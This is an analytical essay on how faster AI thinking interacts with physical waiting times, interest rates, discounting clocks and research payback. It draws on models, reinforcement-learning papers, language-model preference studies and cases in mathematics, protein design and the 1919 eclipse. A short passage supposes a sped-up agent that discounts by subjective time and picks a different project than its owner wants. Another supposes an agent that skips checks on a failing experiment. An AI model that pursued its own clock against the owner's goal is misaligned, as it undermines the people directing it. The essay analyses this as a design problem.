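|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 28 months |
| 10 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 100 | 0.80 | 10.5 months |
| without limit | 0.81 | 10.3 months |

Raising throughput from 1 to 10 more than doubles the growth rate. Raising it from 10 to 100 adds less than a fifth, and any further increase adds at most about 2 per cent. Even if the researchers finish their thinking instantly, they still have to wait half a year for the system that uses it, and each cycle multiplies the gain by at most 1.5.

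In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, every delay shrinks as the chips improve. Burtsev holds τ fixed, so the doublings end up taking equal calendar time.

The result comes from a model, not a measurement. Burtsev writes that existing evidence does not provide separate estimates of the strength of the feedback, the share that survives and the rate at which progress gets harder. He chose half a year for τ as a plausible figure and calls his scenarios demonstrations, not forecasts. The limit also assumes that R and τ stay constant. In his fuller model, R eventually falls below 1 as a research approach nears exhaustion, and a new approach may raise it again.

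The best reply is that only part of a development cycle is waiting. The rest is planning, coding and analysis, which faster thought shortens, and an agent may also find a way to train or test a successor in less time. If τ falls to a quarter of a year, the limit doubles to 1.62 a year and gains double every five months. So we can conclude little from the formula until someone measures how much of a real cycle is thought.

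Progress may be fast even when calendar time limits it. Burtsev's simulations measure the time between two illustrative thresholds, which he labels artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. The step takes 72 years without feedback and 0.45 years with his strongest feedback, although the fixed cycle, τ, is half a year throughout. The cycle rules out unlimited growth in these simulations, but a very large advance can still take less than one cycle.

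### The price of speed

Payback also depends on what the thinking costs, and Hanson thinks that people who imagine very fast researchers overlook this. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he defended his book about an economy of brain emulations against the claim that full AI would follow the first emulations within hours. His critics imagined a million top researchers, each running at a million times human speed. They multiplied the researchers' number, speed and talent to conclude that research would go a hundred billion times faster than today, so that three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second.

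Hanson replied that an emulation running a million times faster costs at least a million times as much. A million of them would cost at least as much as a trillion emulations at human speed, and the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford that. He added that most innovation does not come from formal research, and that where progress has been measured, it seems to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers, so four times the researchers would produce only twice the progress. He would also expect countries that spend more on research to grow much faster if returns were proportional, but they don't.

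*Superintelligence 6*, part of the reading guide to Bostrom's book, compares government funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with indicators of technical progress and finds surprisingly little relationship. This was an informal look at one field, but it also supports the view that payback stays tied to the calendar.

Hanson's case depends mostly on the cost. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, so with the square root alone, three centuries of progress would still take only about eight hours. At more modest speeds, though, the square root and the cost together strongly affect payback.

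A hypothetical project with no physical waits would take ten years at human speed and cost one million a year. Multiplying its yearly research effort, and so its yearly cost, by some number would speed up progress by the square root of that number.

| Research effort | Years of research | Total cost (millions) | Payback if it earns 20 million a year | Payback if it earns 5 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
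| ×1 | 10 | 10 | 10.5 years | 12 years |
| ×5 | 4.5 | 22 | 5.6 years | 8.9 years |
| ×20 | 2.2 | 45 | 4.5 years | 11.2 years |
| ×100 | 1 | 100 | 6 years | 21 years |

Payback is quickest when the multiplier equals the yearly income divided by the yearly cost at human speed, which is 20 for the more valuable invention and 5 for the other. With a higher multiplier, the organisation gets its result sooner but takes longer to recover the money. For the less valuable invention, a hundredfold effort finishes nine years earlier than a human team but recovers its cost nine years later.

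Much depends on whether the square root applies to researchers' speed as well as their number. Hanson thinks that doubling their speed wouldn't come close to doubling useful innovation either. But a single faster researcher avoids some of the losses that come with adding people. If output were proportional to speed, the hundredfold effort would still cost ten million in total and would finish in about five weeks. The result also depends on the price of thought. If running a software researcher at human speed cost 1,000 a year, a hundredfold speed-up would cost 100,000 a year, roughly one scientist's salary. Hanson's arithmetic is decisive against a million researchers at a million times human speed, but much weaker against a few at a hundred times.

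His post also assumed that, at past rates of progress, full AI built by ordinary methods was two to four centuries away. A reader has since commented that it "has aged badly", but that criticism applies to the forecast, not to the argument about cost.

Hanson argued that very fast researchers would speed up most fields, not just AI. He conceded that fields that depend only moderately on physical rates can spend more to compensate, so their innovation slows only modestly. This implies that payback stays closely tied to the calendar only where physical processes dominate.

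A laboratory can spend more money to shorten a chain of experiments, even when each depends on the result of the one before. Suppose the first experiment has four possible results, and each calls for a different second experiment. The laboratory can run all four versions of the second at the same time as the first, then discard the three it doesn't need. It does five experiments instead of two and halves the wait. The number of runs grows quickly with the length of the chain: five successive experiments with four possible results each would take 341 runs instead of five. The method also fails whenever a later experiment needs something that the earlier one has to grow.

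## Which clock the agent's goals count

For an agent at s = 100 that keeps running through the waits, the ten-year invention takes 2.08 calendar years or 208 subjective years. If the agent's goals depend on delay in calendar years, speed gives it more reason to start by lengthening its planning horizon, up to the limit set by the waiting. Speed shortens the horizon if the goals depend on subjective years instead, and the agent may then turn down research that a person would gladly begin.

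### Three ways to count one delay

Economists usually model impatience with exponential discounting, in which a result loses the same proportion of its weight for every unit of delay. At a discount rate r, a result that arrives after time t has the weight

e^(−rt).

At 5 per cent a year, a result ten years away has a weight of 0.61, and one about fourteen years away has a weight of 0.5. The formula keeps preferences consistent over time. Someone who prefers a large prize in year eleven to a smaller one in year ten will still prefer it when year ten arrives, because only the gap between the two dates matters.

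The t in the formula could measure any of three durations. For a project with thinking work W and waiting time P, it could be the calendar duration, W/s + P, or the subjective time of an agent that runs through the waits, W + sP. If the operator pauses the agent and stops its clock during each wait, t could be just W. The table calculates the weights under all three for the invention with eight years of thought and two of waiting, at 5 per cent a year.

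| Speed factor s | Calendar clock | Subjective clock, agent runs through the waits | Subjective clock, agent paused during the waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.00003 | 0.67 |

If the agent discounts on the calendar clock, most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in speed, and no speed can raise the payoff's weight above 0.905, because two years of waiting remain. If it discounts on the running subjective clock, the result becomes almost worthless to it. At s = 100, a rate of 5 per cent per subjective year equals a continuous rate of 500 per cent per calendar year, so a payoff loses half its weight every seven weeks.

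Speed can therefore change which project the agent chooses. Suppose the invention is worth 100 and the alternative is a mathematical theory worth 10, which takes twenty years of thought and no waiting. An agent with a calendar clock prefers the invention at every speed. With the running subjective clock, the theory's discounted value is 3.7 at every speed, while the invention's falls from 61 at human speed to 25 at s = 10 and 0.003 at s = 100. The agent switches to the theory at a speed factor of about 29. An owner who speeds up the agent beyond that to get the invention sooner would get the theory instead.

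The owner could prevent this by lowering the discount rate as the speed rises. At s = 100, a rate of 0.05 per cent per subjective year gives the same weights as 5 per cent per calendar year. Choosing a clock therefore means choosing whether to rescale the discount rate when the agent gets faster.

Which clock to use depends on the reason for discounting. Interest on borrowed money accrues in calendar time, and so does the risk that an operator will retire the system. Other risks may grow with use. If each subjective year of thought brings some chance that the agent's goals drift or its records become corrupted, the agent should discount for that risk in subjective time. A simple preference for having things sooner could follow either clock.

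An agent may have both kinds of reason to discount. Suppose it discounts at 4 per cent per calendar year and another 1 per cent per subjective year. A human with these rates gives the invention a weight of 0.61, as before. The weight rises to a peak of 0.73 at s = 4, then falls to 0.68 at s = 10 and 0.12 at s = 100. Even a small subjective discount rate can make a very fast agent less patient than a human, because each calendar year of waiting contains s subjective years.

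### Discounting by the step

The same problem arises in practice in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its results. The standard discount applies per step, where a step is one round of observing and acting. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, each step of delay cuts a reward's weight by 1 per cent. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, give the usual rule of thumb that the horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps here.

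They distinguish algorithmic time, the number of steps, from physical time. If each step lasts δt, the physical horizon is about δt/(1 − γ). A hundred steps take a hundred days for an agent that acts once a day, about four days for one that acts hourly, and 100 minutes for one that acts every minute. An agent that keeps the same γ while its steps get shorter becomes, in their words, "increasingly short-sighted". Discounting by steps works like the running subjective clock, but it counts steps instead of years of thought.

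Their remedy is to raise γ to the power of the step length, so that a factor of 0.99 per day becomes about 0.9996 per hour. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) gives the example of a robot that samples every 30 milliseconds. A factor of 0.5 per second looks extremely impatient, but for this robot it is about 0.98 per step. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), which trains controllers for a type of rocket engine, applies a similar rule. In one set-up, the controller acts every 10 units of simulated time and has a physical horizon of 100 units, which gives γ = 0.9. Halving the interval between actions would raise γ to 0.95.

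Rescaling the discount does not make a fast agent as good at planning as a slow one. The engine study notes that shorter steps put more actions inside the same physical horizon, so the agent must divide credit for a reward among more of them. Tallec and colleagues prove that the effect of any single action on the long-run outcome shrinks in proportion to the length of the step, so estimation errors can eventually hide the difference between a good action and a bad one. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, a standard algorithm did worse on two of the walking and running tasks as steps got shorter, even with a correctly scaled discount. Their redesigned algorithm held up on three of the five tasks but was not clearly stable on a fourth, and results on the fifth were too noisy to show a pattern. These experiments tested how agents learn to balance and walk, so they show only that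 a second source of short-sightedness exists, not how much it would affect research.

A per-step discount also has an odd effect on waiting. The usual discounted return gives full weight to the reward that follows the first step, however long that step lasts. If an agent with γ = 0.99 runs a ninety-day experiment as its first step, the reward that follows is not discounted at all.

| How the agent waits | Steps | Weight of the result |
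|---|---|---|
| Sleeps until the experiment ends | 1 | 1 |
| Checks once a day | 90 | 0.41 |
| Checks once an hour | 2,160 | less than a billionth |

The calendar delay is the same in every row. An agent with this objective has good reason to sleep for ninety days without checking, even if a check on the third day would have revealed a broken incubator.

De Asis and Sutton proposed discounting by elapsed time from the first step onwards, so a very long delay reduces the credit an action receives. They tested this on a simulated robot joint that made decisions at irregular intervals, averaging 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds, with an occasional lapse of about a second. Their version never did worse than the usual one once both were well tuned, and its advantage grew with the interval. Other researchers have built elapsed time into the problem itself. In *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous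 Options* (2022), the agent chooses how long each action lasts, so the discount factor varies with its choice. *About Time* (2025) discounts each reward by the clock time at which it arrives, including any delays the agent has chosen.

Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Let it Cook*, use both clocks. In most of their tasks, the agent loses a point for every time step that passes and, in a separate tally, a point for every decision it makes. Elapsed time takes priority, and the number of decisions only breaks ties. The agent can commit to a long wait in a single decision, such as standing still for 15 of the 18 steps a soup takes to cook. On some tasks, agents waited for more than half the time without finishing any later than agents that never waited. In a task where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, even short waits made agents finish later. Long waits also leave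 the agent free for a second task. A research agent with this objective would finish as early as possible in calendar time and would gain nothing from checking a furnace every second.

### Minds that choose their speed

So far the speed factor has been fixed, but an agent or its owner may be able to choose it. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of brain emulations, or ems, in which speed can be chosen. He argues that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, so speed becomes an ordinary business decision. In his scenario, managers and programmers run fast, ems usually run faster at leisure than at work, and the typical speed is about a thousand times human speed.

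The choice of speed depends partly on how quickly skills go out of date. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that the em economy could double in a month or less. He expects a typical em to run fast enough to fit a working life of at least a hundred subjective years into one doubling, so its early training would stay useful throughout its career. At s = 1,000, one month is 83 subjective years, and reaching a century takes s = 1,200. The book adds that if ems ran much slower than this, their jobs would change before their careers ended.

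These workers' careers are very long in subjective time but very short on the calendar. For an em at s = 1,000, a two-year experiment lasts 2,000 subjective years. Hanson expects minds to become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries, so several generations of workers would pass before the result arrived. The economy would have doubled 24 times by then, making it about 17 million times larger. Such a project would need an institution that was willing to fund it across all those careers and expected the result still to matter.

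This economy's rapid growth depends less on fast thinking than on factories being able to make new workers as fast as they make machines. Hanson calls it a myth that faster minds should greatly increase growth. He derives a doubling time of a few weeks partly from the time today's factories need to produce their own mass in goods, and partly from the historical trend in growth rates. In this scenario, physical production sets the calendar pace and minds choose speeds to suit it. The scenario rests on extrapolation, and nobody has emulated a human brain, but it shows how a very fast mind could end up with a calendar horizon of weeks.

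An em that does have to wait can slow down or stop. Katja Grace, who researches AI forecasts, explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (2015) that running at half speed needs about half the computing power but the same memory to store the mind's contents, so slowing down saves money until memory becomes the main expense. From rough estimates of the brain's capacity and the relative prices of memory and processors, Hanson put the slowest worthwhile speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed. His middle estimate was a ten-billionth, at which one calendar year passes in about three milliseconds of subjective time.

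On these figures, storing a mind for a year costs about as much as the computing for those three milliseconds of thought. Even at the fastest end of the range, it costs only as much as about half a minute of thought. The pause assumed in the paused column of the first table therefore costs very little in hardware. But in a fast-growing economy, the mind's skills and its owner's past investment can both lose their value during the pause.

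### Interest rates and growth

Even an agent that does not mind waiting may depend on investors who could have put their money elsewhere. Their discount rate runs on the calendar. Economists often describe it with the Ramsey rule, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain in a forum post on AI and financial markets:

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate and g is the growth rate. The term ρ is time discounting, which includes the chance of dying before the money comes back, and σ measures how much people want to keep their consumption steady over time. If people expect to be much richer next year, they have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer higher interest to persuade them.

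With σ = 1 and ρ at 1 per cent, raising growth from 2 to 30 per cent a year lifts the real interest rate from 3 to 31 per cent. A payoff ten years away keeps 74 per cent of its value at the lower rate but less than 5 per cent at the higher one. Even perfect patience (ρ = 0) would reduce the higher rate only to 30 per cent.

The project in the earlier payback example costs one million at the start, takes two years of research and then earns half a million a year. At 3 per cent, it covers its cost with interest after 4.2 years. At the higher rate of 31 per cent, all its future income is worth only about 870,000 at the start, so it never pays back. Research would have to finish within about eighteen months for the project to break even. If research took one month, the project would pay back after 3.3 years. If the two years were unavoidable waiting, the project would fail to pay back at any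 speed factor, although it was a good investment when the economy grew slowly.

This conclusion assumes that the income stays at half a million. If the product's market grew with the economy, its income would rise by 30 per cent a year, which would almost offset the higher interest rate and return payback to about four years. High growth therefore shortens the horizon mainly for gains of a fixed size and for inventions that newer products displace. Hanson expects something similar for physical capital in the em economy, where firms would favour less durable equipment and single-use products.

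The rule also applies only if investors expect large gains. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that rates might rise less if only a small minority expected to become rich, but they think this effect is limited because the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices. They found that higher real interest rates tended to precede faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, but they ran no formal statistical tests, and the observations overlap. The American thirty-year real rate was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022, so lenders were not then demanding anything close to 31 per cent.

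If fast-thinking AI produces rapid growth, it will raise interest rates, and everyone who funds research with borrowed money will favor projects that pay off sooner in calendar time. Faster thinking can therefore make agents less patient even when they all use a calendar clock.

### What language models do with delay

Researchers infer a language model's discount rate from its choices. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard psychological questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller, sooner payment and a larger, later one. Psychologists score the answers with a hyperbolic formula, in which a delay of D days divides a reward's value by 1 + kD. The human comparison group had a k of about 0.013, so a reward delayed by about 77 days lost half its value. The models had a k below 0.005,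 so the same loss took more than 200 days.

This apparent patience was unstable. Asking the models to reason step by step made a small one less patient and a somewhat larger one more patient. In a second test, the researchers offered 20,000 dollars in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and some of the 960 prompts set a deadline for the money. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model Qwen3-4B, the main subject of the study, still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its answers depended largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only those from the leading companies, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, got 95 to 100 per cent right. The smaller Claude models did so using a simple either-or rule that failed at longer horizons.

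The researchers could also change the small model's preference directly. Adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, although adding the pattern more strongly made its writing worse. A developer could therefore change the model's patience without retraining it, at least in this case.

Other experiments find similar instability. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 models at what point they would switch from a sooner payment of about 20 cents to one a few weeks later, and also told them to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini changed their answers substantially in the right direction. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future, Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, and a small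 Llama model answered almost at random. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that the choices of most models it tested, including several reasoning models, did not fit any normal pattern of discounting. Several of these models are now old, and the better results on the deadline test suggest that newer ones handle explicit time limits more reliably.

Questionnaires about calendar delays reveal little about the clock an agent uses in its own work. *EconEvals* (2025), for example, asks a model to choose between 100 dollars now and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years, and calculates the implied annual interest rate. The model chooses on behalf of a user, so its answer may reflect beliefs about what people want. It also answers in seconds, without having to wait for the money. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026)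 comes closer by rewarding agents that hold out until the last minute of a simulation over many turns, but it measures the horizon in steps, so it also cannot show whether an agent counts steps or hours.

An agent also needs some sense of elapsed time to discount by the calendar. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that a model on standby computes nothing, so it has no way to determine how long it has waited unless the next input contains a clue such as a timestamp. While writing, it could estimate elapsed time from the number of tokens it has produced. The researchers showed six models 300 pairs of replies and asked which reply in each pair had taken longer to generate. Without extra clues, the models were right 67 to 92 per cent of the time, mostly by judging length. The researchers then added token counts and false timestamps that made the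 longer reply look quicker. Two small models followed the timestamps only 13 and 16 per cent of the time, while two reasoning models did so 94 and 99 per cent of the time.

*ChronoState* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents that ignored the time between turns relied on outdated information or needlessly repeated tool calls. Its own method gives the model the elapsed time as a separate numerical input.

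Some models learn to time a wait when given feedback. In *Learning to Wait*, She, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four models start simulated jobs on a computer cluster that took 35, 45 or 55 seconds on average. Each model chose how long to sleep before checking, and received feedback on its timing after each of 12 rounds. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with generous waits and shortened them, while GPT-5.1 was close from the start. Qwen3-next always slept for 60 seconds, which was long enough for every job. The prompt had advised the models to start with a cautious wait and shorten it, so the improvement came partly from following instructions. The experiment also does not show whether a model would value the result of a job that takes two years.

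Very little is known about which clock a real system follows when it plans over months, or whether it follows any clock consistently. None of these experiments varied the model's speed while keeping the physical delay the same. A direct test would run the same model on two sets of hardware that differ only in speed, and let it choose between a quick project and a better one with a longer physical wait. If its goals count calendar time, the faster copy should accept the wait at least as often as the slower one. If they count its own thinking time, the faster copy should accept the wait less often, unless it can sleep until the result arrives.

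## How far thinking can replace physical experiments

Extra thinking helps a fast agent avoid waiting only where thought can replace some of what it is waiting for. Mathematics involves almost no waiting. In other fields, people have waited years for an eclipse or a better machine, and a faster thinker might have waited nearly as long.

### Mathematics

Mathematics comes closest to research with P = 0, because a proof needs no instruments and no cultures to grow. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them largely the work of an unreleased model, and sorted them into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If every attempt took three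 hours, 4,000 attempts would take 500 days in sequence but three hours in parallel. One manuscript contains a claimed solution to the free group factor problem, a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s.

Checking the results takes longer. About 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, together 2.4 per cent of the total. Outside specialists had barely begun to read the papers by then.

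The results have little independent confirmation so far. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians says that its involvement does not validate them, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, although Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described them as confirmed by the group. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would show how often three hours of thought is enough.

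A Lean proof doesn't show that a result is new. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with Lean proofs, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Two months later, the model was producing mathematics faster than OpenAI could formalise it. OpenAI released 37 times as many families of results, with Lean proofs for fewer than half of them.

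The longest wait follows OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The company said in September that its agents found an answer in 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, says the problem is "apparently" solved. Its rules require at least two years between publication and an award, about 170 times as long as finding and verifying the answer took. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas, then spent some 15 million dollars on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations. If the cost was anywhere near that figure, the prize alone would not cover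 it.

Even without a prize, people have to read the work before they can build on it. If a specialist needed two weeks for each manuscript, all 722 would take one person almost 28 years. The writer in Information Age reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. An AI that wants a theorem only as a step in its own next proof could rely on the Lean check. If the benefit depends on human mathematicians, the AI has to wait for them, even though the work needs no physical experiment.

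### Predicting proteins

Protein structure prediction is the best-known case of computation replacing measurement. Determining one structure in the laboratory often took months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures almost as accurately as experiments could determine them. But it depended on earlier experiments, because DeepMind had trained it on roughly 170,000 structures collected since 1971 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. If each structure had taken only three months, the archive would represent more than 40,000 years of laboratory work.

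Biologists can also use the predictions to search for proteins. The Innovative Genomics Institute describes how Jennifer Doudna's laboratory combined AlphaFold 2 structures with older software to find previously unidentified Cas13 enzymes, which belong to the CRISPR family. Biologists usually search for similar amino acid sequences, but this can miss related proteins whose shapes have stayed similar while their sequences diverged. But a predicted shape does not show whether an enzyme works in a cell, or how well.

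Designing a new protein raises the same difficulty. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that machine learning has cut the time engineers need to design a binder from months per target to days or weeks of expert effort, but that testing designs in the laboratory still takes weeks. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude models tried to design binders for 15 targets and succeeded on 14. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that these figures are the company's own, though two outside firms made and tested the proteins.

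Improving designs, unlike producing them faster, can reduce testing time. The table shows how many designs a laboratory must test to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one binder, assuming each design succeeds or fails independently. The two rates for RBX1, a regulatory protein, come from eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*.

| Source of designs | Share that bind | Designs to test |
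|---|---|---|
| Human entrants in an earlier competition, RBX1 | 3.7% | 80 |
| Typical in the field, by Anthropic's estimate | 10–15% | 19–29 |
| Claude models, 15 targets | 22–35% | 7–13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, RBX1 | 40% | 6 |

A laboratory that can test 80 designs at once gets its answer in one round whichever row applies, so better designs save materials but not time. If a laboratory can test only six per round, a success rate of 3.7 per cent per design gives it a one-in-five chance of success each round, and it needs about five rounds on average. At 40 per cent, it almost always needs one. With four-week rounds, the average wait falls from about twenty weeks to just over four. In *Arc Discoveries*, Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, gives a similar account of Germinal, the institute's antibody design method. Its success rate of up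 to 22 per cent means researchers screen perhaps a few dozen candidates in the laboratory where they once screened thousands.

Reading results is also faster. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 raw files from two kinds of chemical analysis, and the model interpreted them in 23 and 19 minutes. A contract laboratory had already made the compound and run the instruments.

### Laboratories that plan their own rounds

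In a closed-loop laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots perform them and the results determine the next choice. Such a laboratory removes the pauses in which people analyse data and plan. If a project needs n rounds, each with τ of bench time and h of thought at human pace, it lasts

D = n(h/s + τ).

In *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (2025), Singh, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Illinois used software to propose mutations to two enzymes, and robots to make the altered enzymes and measure their activity. They ran four rounds in four weeks and tested fewer than 500 variants of each enzyme. By the end, one enzyme was about 16 times more active on the chosen reaction, and the other was about 26 times more active at neutral pH.

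The time spent planning between rounds fell almost to zero. The researchers also saved time by using a mutation method accurate enough that they did not have to stop and check each DNA sequence. The bacteria that made the enzymes still had to grow, and each round still took about a week. A human team that spent an extra week thinking on each round would need eight weeks for the four rounds that the automated laboratory finishes in four weeks. A faster planner could not shorten those four weeks, but one that needed only two rounds would finish in two weeks.

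In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger trial. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 of them over six rounds. The best mixture made protein at a cost about 40 per cent below the previous published record. Once the model had a web browser and the relevant papers, it took three rounds over about two months to beat that record.

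That is almost three weeks per round, though such a reaction runs for less than a day. Most of the time must have gone on preparing reagents, scheduling machines and moving plates, and people still did some of this work. A better-equipped laboratory could shorten these delays, but the time bacteria take to grow is harder to reduce. Neither project compared its speed with that of a human team on the same task, so the performance gains are better established than the time savings.

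### An enzyme system in old data

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system, which Anthropic named ART, has a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA. The row resembles the one in CRISPR that stores the guides directing the gene-editing tool to its target.

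According to the preprint, as reported in Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), 949 agent sessions ran for 21.5 hours and covered 1.94 billion groups of related proteins. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases and narrowed them to 20 candidates for people to read about. An expert would need weeks or even months to do this, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

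The data were already public. Researchers had published the genome of one of the viruses, MarsHill, in 2021 and identified the enzyme but not the repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic explain why such features go unnoticed in their preprint on the discovery, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Ordinary software finds only the features its users specify in advance, and experts who might notice something odd can't read billions of sequences.

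Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA directly. When the researchers later pasted the sequences into the prompts of seven models, the four most capable noticed the repeats in at least 90 per cent of attempts. When the same data came as files, along with analysis tools, one model's detection rate fell to 32 per cent. In 39 per cent of its attempts, it never read a long enough stretch to see more than one repeat. The model did worse with the tools because it relied on them instead of reading the DNA.

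Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had already been studying these enzymes for four years. He told *The New York Times* that he first found them in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. His group had used the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude located by itself. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts to Claude.

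Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to those conversations. Rodríguez Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove that it used any of it. He thinks the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). His work is unpublished, so outsiders cannot compare the two findings.

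Four years is more than 1,600 times as long as 21.5 hours, but the two periods cover different work. The four years included a doctorate and the analysis of what the enzymes do, while the 21.5 hours cover only the search. Anthropic formed its biology group in the spring, so the whole project took up to about six months, including laboratory tests by human scientists. The search also relied more on many copies working at once than on the speed of each one. If all 949 sessions ran throughout, they used about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten years of one person's working time. Genome searches divide easily among copies, so this result is weak evidence of what a single fast mind could do.

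The search shortened the step from public data to a promising candidate, but it did not determine what ART does. The array produces distinct short RNA molecules when the virus infects bacteria, so the virus uses it for something. Researchers still have to find out whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses those RNAs and how the system helps the virus, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. Nobody has shown that ART edits genes. If its value lies in a new editing tool, most of the work that determines payback hasn't started.

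### The 1919 eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity to show that a long wait for a test need not hold research back. In the supplement, If Anyone Builds It, they say that the theory waited eight years for a test on new data. That is correct only if the wait began in 1911, when Einstein first calculated how far the Sun should bend starlight. He finished general relativity in November 1915, and astronomers tested it by photographing the eclipse of 29 May 1919, so the completed theory waited three and a half years.

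In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun would bend starlight by about 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), roughly half of the 1.75 that his finished theory predicts. Astronomers tried to measure the bending before he corrected the figure. Rain ruined an attempt in Brazil in 1912. In 1914 the outbreak of war stopped a German expedition in the Crimea, and clouds blocked the view of an American one elsewhere in the Russian Empire. Good photographs that year would probably have contradicted his prediction, but he found the mistake in 1915 by improving the theory, without any measurement of starlight.

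Einstein did have observations of Mercury. Its orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain, and astronomers had known of an unexplained excess since 1859. An earlier version of his theory gave 18 arcseconds, and the finished one gave 43 without any number he could adjust to fit. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares' view that old data can confirm a new theory. At the time, though, some astronomers attributed the excess to unseen matter near the Sun. The bending of starlight was a separate test, and such matter could not explain it as easily.

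The eclipse measurements were also less consistent than the supplement suggests when it describes them as agreeing "precisely" with Einstein. In their 1920 report, Dyson, Eddington and Davidson gave 1.98 arcseconds from one telescope at Sobral in Brazil and 1.61 from the island of Príncipe. A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value, but they set that result aside because the instrument had lost focus. The evidence favoured Einstein, but someone relying on it alone would have had some reason to wait for measurements from the next eclipse.

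Waiting for the eclipse did little to slow theoretical work. Karl Schwarzschild found the first exact solution to Einstein's equations within weeks of their publication, and Einstein applied them to the whole universe in 1917, both without the eclipse results. Researchers can keep developing a theory while they wait for a test when they are already fairly confident of the answer.

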